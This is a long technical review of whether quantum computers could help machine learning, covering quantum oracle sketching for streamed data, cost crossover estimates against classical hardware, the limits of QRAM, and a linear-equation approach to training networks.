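For a problem with N unknowns or features, the quantum machine needs a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log N. A classical machine of size N^0.99, or N to any other power below 1, is too small if it gets only as many samples as the quantum machine needs. For a billion features, N^0.99 is about 800 million. If the pattern behind the data keeps changing, a classical machine this small needs a number of samples that grows faster than any fixed power of N. The quantum guarantees hold only if the data is sparse and new examples do not fall too close to the border between the two classes. The gap in memory could not be much larger, because a classical machine with somewhat more than N bits can store the data and simulate the small quantum computer.

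### Building a query from samples

Earlier quantum algorithms for these tasks query the data in superposition, which usually means assuming QRAM. A long sequence of gates can replace the QRAM, but then a classical memory has to hold the list of gates, which is as long as the dataset. The new method, quantum oracle sketching, builds each query out of the passing samples instead. ("Oracle" is the theorists' word for the operation that answers a query.)

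The simplest case is a hidden table with a 0 or a 1 at each of N addresses. The algorithm needs an operation that flips the sign of the amplitude at every address holding a 1, like the query in Grover search. One can picture a complex amplitude as an arrow, and turning the arrow by 180° flips its sign. The machine makes this turn in small steps:

1. It receives a sample, which consists of a random address x and the value stored there.
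2. If the value is 1, it turns the amplitude of x by 180° × N/M, where M is the number of samples it will use for this query. If the value is 0, it does nothing.
3. It discards the sample and waits for the next one.

After M samples, each address has come up about M/N times, so the amplitude at each address holding a 1 has turned by about 180°. With four addresses and 400 samples, for example, each step is 1.8° and each address comes up about 100 times. That count typically varies by about 9 either way, so the final angle is off by about 16°.

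The typical error in the angle is proportional to √(N/M). Errors in opposite directions largely cancel when averaged over the random samples, leaving an error in the measured probabilities proportional to the square, N/M. Keeping the error of one query down to ε therefore takes about N/ε samples. The number of samples stays this low because each sample rotates the amplitude of only one address. If the rotations affected overlapping parts of the state, their errors could compound until a single query needed about N² samples, which would eliminate the advantage.

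An algorithm that makes Q queries must keep the error of each query to ε/Q and needs fresh samples for each one. Each query therefore takes about NQ/ε samples, and the whole run takes about NQ²/ε. Zhao and colleagues proved that this scaling is optimal.

For N = 10⁹, Q = 10 and ε = 0.1, with constant factors set to one, a run takes 10¹² samples. At 10,000 updates per second, that is about three years, and the quantum computer has to protect its quantum state from errors throughout. A classical computer could store the table in 125 megabytes. It would need about 2 × 10¹⁰ random samples to cover every address, which would take about six hours at a million samples per second.

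Real data are messier than this table. If the source tends to repeat each sample R times, the machine needs about R times as many samples, because the repeats add no new information. The team also extended the method from tables to vectors and sparse matrices, which lets successors of the HHL algorithm run on streamed data.

### Getting a small model out

At the end of a classification run, the weights are the amplitudes of a few dozen qubits, and listing them all would take an enormous number of runs. Predicting a label requires only the overlap between the weights and the new example, including its sign. An ordinary measurement gives only the square of the overlap, so overlaps of 0.2 and −0.2 both produce a probability of 4%. The Hadamard test recovers the sign by using an extra qubit to make the states encoding the weights and the example interfere. The chance of measuring 0 on that qubit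 is (1 + overlap)/2, which is 60% for an overlap of 0.2 and 40% for −0.2.

Zhao and colleagues combined this test with classical shadows, a technique that Hsin-Yuan Huang, Richard Kueng and John Preskill published in 2020. The quantum computer prepares the same state many times, measures each copy in a randomly chosen way and records the outcomes. A classical computer can later use these records to estimate many properties of the state, even ones not chosen in advance. Here the records form a small classical model that can label any number of new sparse examples. Holevo's bound still holds, because the model contains only what such predictions require, not the full list of weights. But each record requires another run on fresh samples, which would take another three years at the rate in the example above, unless many machines worked in parallel.

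### Why a small classical machine fails

To prove that classical machines need so much memory, the team devised a task in which each useful piece of information is scattered over successive blocks of about N noisy samples, so a machine has to remember something from one block and combine it with the next. A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits across each boundary between blocks. M samples contain about M/N boundaries, so it can gather at most about S × M/N bits. If a classical algorithm needs Q_C queries to find the answer, S × M/N must be at least Q_C, which means M × S must be at least about N × Q_C. The quantum machine uses about NQ² samples (for a fixed error), and a classical machine limited to the same number needs at least about Q_C/Q² bits of memory.

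A quadratic saving in queries therefore gives no memory advantage. For example, Grover search replaces N queries with √N, so the bound is 1. If the saving is by a larger power than quadratic, theorists call the memory advantage exponential because the quantum machine's size grows only with log N, but the advantage can be negligible in practice. If Q_C is N and Q is N^0.49, the bound is N^0.02, which is about 1.5 for a billion addresses.

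Zhao and colleagues got their much stronger bound from Forrelation, the problem of determining how strongly one table of values correlates with the Fourier transform of another (a description of that table as a sum of regular patterns). A few quantum queries can replace nearly N classical ones in solving it. Since linear equations can encode any quantum computation, the team could write Forrelation as a linear system. They also wrote it as a classification problem and a dimension reduction problem.

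The hard cases are thus artificial, like those in the discrete-logarithm proof. The team replies that their quantum algorithm, unlike many earlier ones, works on any dataset that meets the stated conditions and is not tailored to the hard cases. They add that an equally general classical algorithm would have to handle the hard cases too. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but sorting film reviews does not require a method that works on every possible dataset. If a few thousand informative words are enough to classify the reviews, a small classical machine will do, and the theorem does not rule that out.

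### Film reviews and blood cells

Experiments are needed to tell whether natural data cause similar trouble for classical machines. The team examined four datasets: IMDb film reviews, RNA measurements from about 68,000 single blood cells, newsgroup posts, and chemical compounds that may bind to the clotting protein thrombin. They reported that fewer than 60 logical qubits could match the results of classical methods that needed 10,000 to a million times as much memory.

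The researchers obtained these figures without running the quantum algorithm, which would be too large to simulate. The theorems guarantee that the algorithm converges to the exact solution, so the researchers calculated that solution classically and used it as the quantum machine's result. They did simulate the sketching step on small tables, vectors and matrices with dimensions of up to 1,000, and the number of samples grew as predicted.

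They then calculated the number of qubits from a formula. For n examples with d features each, and at most s nonzero entries in any row or column of the data table, classifying one new example takes 2⌈log₂(n + 2d)⌉ + ⌈log₂(s + 1)⌉ + 4 qubits, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 50,000 examples, 100,000 features and s = 1,000, the formula gives 50 qubits. Doubling both the examples and the features adds only two qubits.

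For the classical methods, the researchers counted stored numbers, meaning every nonzero entry for a method that keeps the whole table and every feature weight for a streaming method. This treats a logical qubit and a stored number as equal units, although a logical qubit needs far more hardware. In the critical essay *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI*, the philosopher of physics Hagar estimates that 60 logical qubits would take hundreds of thousands of physical ones on current designs. Sixty million stored numbers, a million times as many, fit into 240 megabytes, a small part of an ordinary phone's memory.

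The size of the gap also depends on the classical method. Most of the streaming methods save memory by merging features at random. The team also tried two that track the most informative features, and these raised accuracy by up to seven percentage points at intermediate sizes. Every streaming method still needed more than 10,000 stored numbers to match the quantum result on three of the datasets, and more than 2,000 on the thrombin data. Those minimums are only about 170 and 30 times the number of qubits, so the advantage over the best streaming methods could be smaller than the headline range.

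The comparison left out methods tuned to a particular dataset, which are the real competition in practice, as the newsletter article *Quantum advantage on classical data* points out. It also left out the number of samples. The researchers concede that a simple estimate from their own bounds would give impractical numbers for real datasets. For example, if the overlap that decides a label is around 10⁻⁴, a plain Hadamard test needs about 10⁸ repetitions. They expect the true requirement to be lower, since a rough estimate of the overlap often has the right sign, but say they would have to simulate the complete circuits to find out. In the original abstract they wrote that they "validate" the advantage in real-world applications, but they have since changed this to "provide evidence for".

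### Less memory but no less time

A classical machine with memory of order N has a running time comparable to the quantum machine's, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may be faster in practice because its gates are faster. Hagar therefore describes the result as "a memory compression, not a speedup". Zhao and colleagues do claim a large time advantage over classical machines with less memory, which is proven for changing data and, for fixed data, holds against the best known classical algorithms. Hagar also objects to a passage in the first version of the paper in which they extrapolated to larger machines "while ignoring the exponential runtime overhead". The revised version refers instead to a running time roughly proportional to N. Both descriptions are correct, because N is exponential in the number of qubits.

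The same trade-off applies to the most quoted claim about the result. In *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a post on the Quantum Frontiers blog, Zhao writes that a quantum computer with only 300 logical qubits could beat a classical one that used every atom in the observable universe, but that observing this advantage would take datasets and processing times on the same scale. At a billion samples per second, reading 10⁸⁰ samples (roughly one per atom) would take 10⁷¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

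The memory saving matters most when data arrive faster than they can be stored. Zhao's example is the Large Hadron Collider, which produces petabytes of data per hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. A quantum machine could in principle process the whole stream and extract a classifier from it, while a classical machine without enough storage would have to repeat the experiment many times. But the quantum machine would have to keep up with the data, and one petabyte per hour is about 280 billion bytes per second, far more than it could take in at 10,000 updates per second. The team says most of the operations can happen in any order, so parallel hardware might speed them up considerably. Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026), in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, are more cautious, although McClean also worked on the original proof. They write that without much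 faster data loading, the running time may remain a barrier to practical use.

Zhao expects this application to arrive before codebreaking, which he says needs about a thousand logical qubits. That comparison doesn't account for the length of the computation. If each of the 10¹² updates in the earlier example took 100 gates, a run would take 10¹⁴ operations and need an error rate per operation of around one in 10¹⁴ or lower. This is close to the one in 10¹⁵ that Troyer and colleagues give for codebreaking. A 60-qubit machine for this application would be smaller than a codebreaking machine, but its qubits would have to be nearly as reliable.

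### A first test of the circuits

Present quantum computers are also poorly suited to this method because users normally submit a complete circuit and get the results afterwards, while quantum oracle sketching needs new data to steer a computation already under way. Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, therefore tried an offline version. A classical computer collects the samples for each query, adds up the rotations for each address and writes the result into a circuit before the quantum run starts. This produces the same quantum operation but gives up the proven memory advantage, because the classical computer has to store the circuit.

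Markidis tested it on 32 artificial DNA sequences, made by mutating four parent sequences eight times each. For each sequence, the task was to find another with the same parent by comparing how often short strings of letters occur. In simulations without hardware noise, one query built from 8,192 samples was enough for 99% accuracy. With eight queries, passing 98% took 16,384 samples in total, about as many as there were strings in the collection. For two or more queries, the error grew roughly as Q²/M, which fits the theory. The matches became reliable well before the similarity scores were exact, so some applications may need far fewer samples than the worst-case bounds suggest.

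The circuits were much too long for existing hardware. For a smaller collection that needed nine qubits, 1,024 samples produced a circuit about a million steps deep, with around 1,000 two-qubit gates per sample. Merging repeated addresses reduced the depth to between 418,000 and 962,000 steps. Markidis assumed that each qubit interacts only with its neighbours in a line. A better-connected machine would need fewer gates, but even several hundred thousand is far too many for physical qubits without error correction.

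### When the order of the data matters

A memory advantage can also depend on the order in which data arrive. Suppose a stream contains the bits of a hidden string and claims about whether certain pairs of bits are equal, and the task is to tell whether the claims are all true or all false. If all n bits come first, a classical machine has to store about √n of them, while a quantum machine needs only about log n qubits. If the bits and claims arrive in random order, the quantum advantage disappears, because a claim soon turns up and the classical machine can store it and wait for its two bits.

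The classical lower bound of Zhao and colleagues relies on samples that arrive in specially structured blocks, so their memory advantage might depend on that ordering. Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026), in *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams*, showed that an exponential memory advantage can survive a completely random order. Their main example is a version of Yamakawa and Zhandry's search problem, in which the machine sees the values of a random function one by one and has to output a codeword that satisfies a condition at every position. Special ordering is therefore not essential to a memory advantage, but they did not extend the proof to classification or any other learning task. *Exponential quantum space advantage for Shannon entropy estimation in data streams* (2026) reports a related advantage for estimating Shannon entropy, a common statistic that measures how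 evenly the items in a stream are spread over their possible values. The classical memory requirement grows almost in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the relative error, while the quantum requirement grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. But at an error of 1%, 1/ε is just 100, and the quantum method has to read the stream about 100 times.

*Four Ways to Stream* (Voronova, 2026) also describes problems for which quantum memory does not help at all. One is to tell whether a network contains loops of a certain length or loops twice as long, hidden among loose paths. If the loops are long enough, quantum and classical machines both need memory proportional to the size of the network, whatever order the data arrives in.

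Voronova also proved a limit on how often a machine can use its quantum memory, because each measurement uses up the stored state. For questions about pairs of bits like those above, answering m questions from one stored quantum message takes a number of qubits proportional to m, at least when m is below roughly the square root of the number of bits. A machine with a small memory can answer more questions only if it keeps receiving data, so that it can rebuild the state between answers. The method of Zhao and colleagues also needs fresh samples for each repetition.

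### What it would mean for language models

Zhao writes that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models. Developers already train these models on a stream of text, one batch at a time, but they run short of memory for the weights and the intermediate results of the calculation. The theorems prove a saving in that kind of memory for a linear classifier, whose weights are stored as amplitudes. No comparable theorem exists for a network with many layers, because training one is not a single linear problem. Developers also need the finished weights, and reading billions of them out of a few dozen qubits would take an enormous number of runs.

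Time would be an obstacle too. By the rough formula above, with ten queries, a 10% error and 10,000 updates per second, a single run of a linear model with 65 billion features would take about 200 years. Meta's LLaMA model, with the same number of weights, took 21 days to train.

Tomašev and colleagues speculate about a different use. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so they imagine adding a module with fewer than 300 logical qubits that would record everything the model ever processes. They note that the module could answer only certain kinds of questions, and only a limited number of them. It could not reproduce an old conversation, because Holevo's bound limits the text that could be retrieved to about 300 bits. For questions like those in Voronova's theorem, the number of answers could grow only in proportion to the number of qubits, unless the module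 processed the data again.

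## What end-to-end cost estimates find

Several teams have estimated how large a problem must be before a quantum computer becomes the better choice, taking into account clock speeds, prices and the overhead of error correction. For most known uses in deep learning, the problem would have to be far larger than any that developers have. The main exceptions depend on QRAM at a scale that nobody yet knows how to build.

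### The cost of an error-corrected gate

To compute an ordinary function, such as the error of a model, a quantum computer relies on the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. The surface code offers no direct way to perform this gate on logical qubits, so the machine must first distil a special quantum state from noisier copies, and the gate then uses up that state.

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, calculated how long a Toffoli gate takes on error-corrected superconducting hardware. A round of error checking lasts about a microsecond. If one physical operation in a thousand fails, a computation with billions of gates needs a grid about 30 data qubits wide for each logical qubit, which takes roughly 1,800 physical qubits. A Toffoli gate then takes 5.5 × 30 rounds, or about 170 microseconds.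 They multiplied the time by the amount of hardware used and found that the result was about ten billion times larger for this gate than for its counterpart on a classical chip.

They then worked out how long a quantum computer with a quadratic speed-up must run before it catches up with a classical one. Suppose the quantum algorithm evaluates a function M times and the classical algorithm evaluates it M² times. If each evaluation takes t_Q on the quantum machine and t_C on the classical one, the two finish together when M = t_Q/t_C, after t_Q²/t_C. For a function that needs only 100 Toffoli gates, t_Q is 17 milliseconds and t_C is at most 33 nanoseconds, so the machines break even after at least 2.4 hours.

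That comparison uses a single classical core. Most problems with a quadratic speed-up are easy to divide among processors, and error correction alone will probably occupy thousands of classical cores. If 3,000 cores work on the problem instead, breaking even takes about a year. Simulated annealing, a common optimisation method, is a more realistic example. Its break-even time is 320 days against one core and 880 years against a classical version that runs a thousand times faster in parallel.

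*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) assumes a much better quantum computer, with 10,000 logical qubits and gates that take 10 microseconds, and compares it with a single chip like Nvidia's A100. The chip performs 195 trillion 16-bit multiplications a second. The quantum computer performs only 10,500, because each multiplication takes 200 gates in a row and producing the special states uses so many qubits that only 21 multipliers fit on the machine. To beat a special-purpose chip of the same size within two weeks, a quantum algorithm with a quadratic speed-up could use at most 0.2 multiplications per function evaluation, so the function could not include even one.

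Their quantum computer also takes in data 10,000 times more slowly than the chip. They concluded that quantum computers will suit heavy computation on small amounts of data. Training a large model takes heavy computation too, but on large amounts of data.

### A slowdown of 10¹³ per dollar

Gundlach and colleagues compared how much computation a dollar buys on quantum and classical computers. IBM charges $1.60 a second for a 27-qubit superconducting processor. Such processors perform about two million gates a second on each qubit, and error correction slows this about a hundredfold, to 20,000 logical steps a second. Since gates can act on different qubits at the same time, a dollar buys roughly 10⁵ logical operations. An Nvidia H100 graphics processor performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for two to four dollars an hour, so a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations, or 10¹³ times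 as many.

Most of this gap comes from parallelism. The team attributes a factor of about 10³ to slower gates, 10² to error correction, and 10⁸ to the number of operations that graphics processors run in parallel for the same money.

The figure is crude, and two of its simplifications favour the quantum computer. It applies the price of a chip with 27 physical qubits to logical operations, although such a chip is far too small for even one of the logical qubits that Babbush and colleagues assume. It also treats a logical gate as equal to a floating-point operation, although Hoefler and colleagues need 200 gates for one multiplication. However, the figure may also overstate the quantum computer's cost, because the rental price of an experimental device is a poor guide to what a mass-produced one would cost.

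For a classical method that needs N steps, a slowdown of 10¹³ gives these crossover points:

| Steps the quantum method needs | Crossover size N | Cost of the classical run at that size | Quantum running time at 20,000 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| √N (Grover search) | 10²⁶ | $100 million | 16 years |
| Cube root of N | 3 × 10¹⁹ | $30 | 3 minutes |
| Fourth root of N | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 20 cents | 1 second |
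| log₂N | 5 × 10¹⁴ | under a cent | 2 milliseconds |

The Grover search in the first row takes 10¹³ sequential steps. Gundlach and colleagues allow a month for a single computation, in which a machine doing 20,000 steps a second completes only about 5 × 10¹⁰.

Cheaper quantum computers wouldn't solve this problem. In a month, one quantum computer could search at most (5 × 10¹⁰)², or about 3 × 10²¹, items. If checking an item took a single operation, graphics processors could do the same search for about $2,700, while a month on the quantum processor costs about $4 million at IBM's price.

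The stronger speed-ups in the lower rows soon outweigh even a slowdown of 10¹³. The obstacle is finding a method that has such a speed-up, applies to deep learning and can get its data quickly enough.

### Search, matrix multiplication and clustering

The largest search over model settings that Gundlach and colleagues know of involved several hundred experiments. They estimate that Grover search would need about 10²⁴ experiments to be worthwhile, which corresponds to a slowdown of 10¹² rather than 10¹³. Grover search also fails easily when the answers to its queries are partly random. Each setting would therefore have to give the same result every time it was tried, but training normally involves a good deal of randomness.

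They see slightly more hope in searching directly for the weights of a network in which each weight can take only two values. The number of combinations doubles with every added weight, so the problem is certainly large enough, but the time limit still applies. A machine could search 3 × 10²¹ combinations in a month, which is enough for a network with 71 weights, whereas the DeepSeek-V3 language model has 685 billion.

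For multiplying two dense N-by-N matrices, the team considered a quantum method that takes about N²/ε steps, where ε is the allowed error, instead of the usual N³. Setting 10¹³N²/ε equal to N³ gives a crossover at N = 10¹³/ε. Even ignoring the 1/ε factor, the matrices would need 10¹³ rows to reach the crossover, while those in Meta's largest Llama 3 model have about 16,000. In a month, the quantum computer could at best multiply matrices with about 230,000 rows. An H100 running at its rated speed could do the same multiplication in about 12 seconds.

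The attention step of a language model, which compares each token (a word or part of one) with every other, has a similar problem. If each token relates strongly to only a few others, a quantum method needs about N^1.5 steps for a text of N tokens, while the ordinary method needs N². If each quantum step is 10¹³ times slower, the text would have to be at least 10²⁶ tokens long for the quantum method to save time. The largest training datasets contain about 10¹³ tokens in total.

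Clustering is more promising. The standard classical method, k-means, takes about ndk steps to sort n items with d features each into k clusters. A quantum version, q-means, takes about k²d + k^2.5 steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, so adding items barely increases the number of steps. With 10¹³ items, 1,000 features and 1,000 clusters, these formulas give 10¹⁹ classical steps and 10⁹ quantum ones. At the rates above, the classical run would cost $10 and the quantum run $10,000. The quantum method would become cheaper above 10¹⁶ items. Datasets have been growing fast, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers have nearly run out of text on the web, so a thousandfold increase would require other sources, such as synthetic data. Q-means also requires QRAM and data that fall into clean groups.

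To test how much their conclusions depend on uncertain inputs, the team varied the hardware trends and multiplied the running times by factors from 0.001 to 10,000. Matrix multiplication remained out of reach in almost every case, and among the hardware trends only a much faster improvement in gate speed made a real difference. Assumptions that favoured the quantum computer changed little for Grover search, because it still ran into the time limit. Additional qubits hardly helped, since these algorithms need only about log N logical qubits and reach the time limit long before they run out of qubits. The test sets unknown constant factors to one and doesn't cover the discovery of better algorithms.

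### Why QRAM may not rescue the exponential cases

Clustering and several other methods with exponential speed-ups assume that QRAM queries, which look up data in a table, take few computing resources. Jaques and Rattew proved that a quantum circuit for such a query needs about as many gates as the table has bits. A table of N bits can take 2ᴺ forms, and each requires a different circuit. Only about 2ᴳ different circuits have G gates, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, so nearly all tables need close to N gates.

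Google trained its Imagen image generator on about 2⁴³ bits of data. A circuit to query a table of that size would have roughly 10¹³ gates, and a single query would take about 14 years if the gates were performed one by one at 20,000 a second. A parallel circuit could finish in a few dozen rounds, but it would need trillions of logical qubits, and the processors controlling them could usually do the linear algebra just as fast. Jaques and Rattew found one exception, for sparse matrices too large for all the processors to share one memory but small enough that the speed of light doesn't matter.

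Proponents of QRAM hope to avoid these costs with the bucket brigade, a tree of routers in which each bit of the address sets one router on the path to point left or right. In a memory of N cells, only about log₂N routers are on the path to a given cell, so errors elsewhere in the tree have little effect on a query. The error of a query is about p(log₂N)², where p is the error rate of each part. In a simpler design, where each address bit controls a whole level of the tree, error rates of one in a thousand would limit an accurate memory to fewer than 100 cells, according to *Resilience of quantum random access memory to generic noise* (2020).

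Even the bucket brigade needs more accurate hardware than exists now. For 2⁴⁰ cells and an error of 1% per query, p has to be about 6 × 10⁻⁶, whereas Gundlach and colleagues put current gate errors between 0.1% and 1%. Grover search on a list of that length makes about a million queries, so p would have to be below one in a billion. Error correction could achieve that accuracy, but it would have to cover every router, and the resources needed for each query would again be proportional to N. *Oracle Distillation* (2026) notes that this scaling eliminates the quantum advantage in many cases, including Grover search.

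*Heterogeneously error-corrected QRAMs* (2025) describes a design that protects some parts of the memory from errors more strongly than others and needs considerably fewer physical qubits for the same accuracy. Devices built so far are tiny. *Experimental realization of the bucket-brigade quantum random access memory* (2025) reports a test with two layers of routers, enough to address four cells. The experimenters reduced errors by measuring all the routers after each query and keeping only valid runs. They say this is impractical for a large memory because the share of valid runs falls exponentially.

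Energy could also be a problem. Jaques and Rattew consider a memory of 2⁵⁰ bits that loses the energy of one visible photon per bit in each query, and estimate the loss at about a kilojoule. Their figure is too high, because a visible photon carries only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the total is about half a millijoule. Control pulses are a more serious concern. If operating each cell took a billionth of a joule, one query would use about a million joules.

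But ordinary computer memory also uses energy on every cell, since it must refresh its contents every 32 to 64 milliseconds. Zhang, Rattew and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Qubits*, therefore suggest aiming for a QRAM that uses so little energy per cell that its total energy use is comparable to that of ordinary memory. They consider this one of the most feasible routes to a practical advantage for algorithms that need QRAM.

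Their leading candidate is a method that Alexander Dalzell and colleagues published in 2025. It uses a noisy QRAM to prepare many copies of a standard quantum state, combines them into one clean copy, and uses that copy to carry out the query on logical qubits. This last step shifts the addresses by a random amount. A classical computer then computes a table that corrects for the shift and loads it into the QRAM, and the process repeats about log₂N times. The quantum work grows only as a power of log N, but the classical computer has to process all N entries in every round. Zhang and colleagues add that hardware able to do this quickly could also multiply sparse matrices quickly, so the objection about idle processors applies here too.

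Machine learning may need less accuracy than other uses. Language models still work fairly well after developers round their weights to 8 or even 2 bits, and Jaques and Rattew think such models might also tolerate a noisy QRAM. They don't rule out a practical advantage there. But the QRAM would still have to handle large enough problems. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that QRAM errors could limit some algorithms to problem sizes around 2⁴⁰, or 10¹², while even a method that needs only log₂N steps has its crossover at 5 × 10¹⁴. To bring that crossover down to 2⁴⁰, the slowdown would have to fall from 10¹³ to about 3 × 10¹⁰.

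### Training a network by solving linear equations

*Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to train neural networks that can work without QRAM. The method replaces many steps of ordinary training with one very large system of linear equations, which a variant of HHL solves.

Training isn't linear, because each step changes a weight by an amount that depends on products of weights as well as on the weights themselves. Carleman linearization gets around this by treating each product as a separate unknown. Take a network with a single weight u, which each step replaces by 0.9u + 0.1u². If v stands for u², the rule becomes 0.9u + 0.1v, which is linear. Squaring the rule for u gives the rule for v, which is 0.81u² + 0.18u³ + 0.01u⁴. So v depends on higher powers of u, which depend on still higher ones,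 and the method drops all powers above a chosen one. Starting from u = 0.5, two steps of the true rule give 0.45006. Keeping only u and u² gives 0.44775, and adding u³ gives 0.45000.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. A classical computer partly trains the network, then prunes it by setting all but the largest weights to zero.
2. It approximates the training rule by a polynomial and applies the linearization.
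3. It combines the equations for many training steps into a single system, in which each block of equations links the weights at one step to those at the next.
4. The quantum computer loads the few nonzero weights and solves the whole system at once.
5. Repeated measurements recover the largest weights at the final step.

With 65 billion weights, products of up to three weights and 100 training steps, the system has about 3 × 10³⁴ unknowns. Listing them all is impossible, but 115 qubits have enough amplitudes to hold them. The number of quantum steps grows linearly or quadratically with the number of training steps, but only very slowly with the number of weights.

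The proof requires the network to be sparse and the training to be dissipative, which means small errors shrink from one step to the next. In the simplest case, the network's error must curve upwards in every direction around the current weights. Wolf and colleagues call this an unnatural requirement for typical networks.

Liu and colleagues tested how well the linearization holds by training an image classifier with 7 million weights, pruned to the largest 10% of those weights, on classical computers. Their measure of the linearization error fell at first and then grew exponentially. They therefore suggest reading out the weights and reloading them every 100 steps, which resets the error but reduces accuracy somewhat. For a network with 103 million weights, they checked only the curvature. They acknowledge that a different classical training method might be faster than their quantum one.

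### Where the training proposal would break even

Wolf and colleagues priced the proposal in three stages, each including more of the work. They assumed windows of 100 training steps, an error of 1%, and a result with only 100 nonzero weights:

| What the estimate includes | Classical competitor | Crossover size | Time at the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations | Classical solver for the same equations | about 10³ weights | about 10⁹ seconds (30 years) |
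| Loading and readout as well | Classical solver for the same equations | about 10⁶ weights | about 10¹⁹ seconds |
| The whole training pipeline | Ordinary training | about 10²¹ weights | more than 10¹⁹ seconds |

The crossover in the first row is low largely because the quantum algorithm is compared with a slow classical solver. That solver's work grows with the cube of the number of weights, because it has to handle every product of three weights. Nobody would train a network this way on a classical computer, since the work in ordinary training grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

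Readout causes the jump in the second row, because every measurement requires a new run of the solver. The method Liu and colleagues chose takes about r³/ε² runs to recover r weights with an error of ε, which is about 10¹⁰ runs for 100 weights and an error of 1%.

The third row compares the quantum method with ordinary training, and the comparison has to include the work of preparing the quantum method's equations. Their coefficients come from the derivatives of the network's error, so a classical computer must calculate at least one full gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would affect the error. This work is proportional to the number of weights, so the quantum method loses its exponential advantage before the quantum computer starts.

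The remaining speedup is at most a constant factor of about 100, however large the network, because the quantum pipeline calculates one gradient in a window of 100 steps where ordinary training calculates 100. A longer window would raise this limit, but it would also make the equations harder to solve and give the linearization error more time to grow.

A network at the 10²¹-weight crossover would be more than a billion times the size of DeepSeek-V3 and would have only 100 nonzero weights after training. The quantum method stays competitive only if the number of nonzero weights grows more slowly than the fifth root of the total, which is about 145 for 65 billion weights. When Wolf and colleagues assumed that a tenth of the weights remain, the share that Liu and colleagues kept in their tests, they found no crossover in the second and third rows.

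### Assumptions on both sides

Several of these assumptions favour the quantum computer. Wolf and colleagues took a classical speed of 10⁹ operations a second from an earlier study, but an H100 is rated about two million times faster. They assumed that a logical gate takes 10 nanoseconds, whereas Babbush and colleagues used 170 microseconds for a Toffoli gate. They also assumed that the special states these gates need are always ready and that dissipation is present, and they did not count failed runs. Correcting only the classical speed and the gate time would move the last crossover from 10²¹ weights to above 10³¹.

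Other assumptions make the quantum algorithm look slower than it might be. The running time of the team's older linear solver grows as κ²/ε², while that of the better solver Liu and colleagues had in mind grows roughly as κ·log(1/ε). With a condition number κ of about 200 and an error ε of 1%, the older solver takes about 400,000 times as long, if the constants are similar. Readout could also take fewer runs. The theoretical minimum for recovering r weights is on the order of r/ε² measurements, which would mean about a million runs instead of ten billion.

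Together, the better solver and an ideal readout would save a factor of about four billion. With the original speeds, the crossover would then fall to a few hundred billion weights, the size of existing language models. With realistic speeds on both sides, it would be near 10²² weights, so the two sets of corrections roughly cancel. These calculations are rough, but they show that the 10²¹ estimate isn't simply the result of pessimism about quantum computers.

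Wolf and colleagues also assumed that neither the classical nor the quantum computers work in parallel. Developers already spread classical training over thousands of processors. The repeated quantum runs are independent, so developers could also divide them among many quantum computers, which would shorten the wait but not lower the cost. Splitting a single run of the solver among several machines is harder, and nobody has demonstrated it in practice. By their formula, one run at the first crossover takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ gates. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) predicts that quantum computers will become broadly useful at between 10⁹ and 10¹² operations.

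### What would overturn the estimates

For a quadratic speed-up, the break-even time falls with the square of the gate speed. In Babbush and colleagues' annealing example, where the classical side has a thousandfold speed-up from parallel computing, gates ten times faster would cut the break-even time from 880 years to 8.8 years. Gates a hundred times faster would cut it to 32 days, and gates a thousand times faster to under eight hours.

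The first factor of a hundred could come from better error correction. Toffoli gates are about a hundred times slower than the simplest logical gates, mainly because of the special states they use up, and in 2024 Craig Gidney and colleagues published a way to make a related kind of state with far fewer resources. Going further would require faster measurements or different hardware. Light-based quantum computers might have faster gates, but Gundlach and colleagues found too little data to judge them. They also examined trapped ions, which make fewer errors than superconducting qubits but are about a thousand times slower. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US government workshop, says quantum hardware is unlikely ever to beat classical chips in operations per second, so any advantage has to come from needing fewer operations.

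A better algorithm could therefore matter more than better hardware. If the annealing example had a quartic speed-up instead of a quadratic one, the break-even time against a million-fold parallel competitor would fall from 880,000 years to about five hours. Jaques and Rattew say that many quantum algorithms for linear algebra keep at least a quartic speed-up over their dequantized versions. In one example, the quantum computer makes about k queries and the best dequantized method takes about k⁹ steps. They say that even early fault-tolerant machines might benefit from such speed-ups if there were QRAM that needed few resources. Better algorithms can also shrink constant factors. Gundlach and colleagues cite quantum chemistry, where recent algorithms have reduced the overhead by many orders of magnitude.

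A faster solver and a more efficient readout would lower the training proposal's crossover point, but the classical gradient computation would still limit the gain to a factor of about 100. To avoid that limit, the quantum computer would have to generate the coefficients of its equations from a short formula, for example by exploiting symmetries or repeated weights in the network. Wolf and colleagues know of no such formula for neural networks in general.

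## Experiments that put quantum circuits into AI models

Most experiments so far test whether a quantum circuit far too small to save computing time can still make an AI model more accurate or reduce the number of parameters it needs. Researchers replace one layer of an ordinary neural network with a variational circuit of 2 to 32 qubits, or place the circuit next to the layer, and measure the model's performance. The data are usually texts, images or medical records. A classical computer nearly always does the training, and in most studies it also simulates the circuit.

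### Why early successes were misleading

For *Better than classical?* (2024), Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld searched for papers on quantum machine learning with the word "outperform" in the title or abstract. Of 55 relevant papers, about 40% claimed that a quantum model had beaten a classical one, and only three reported that it had not.

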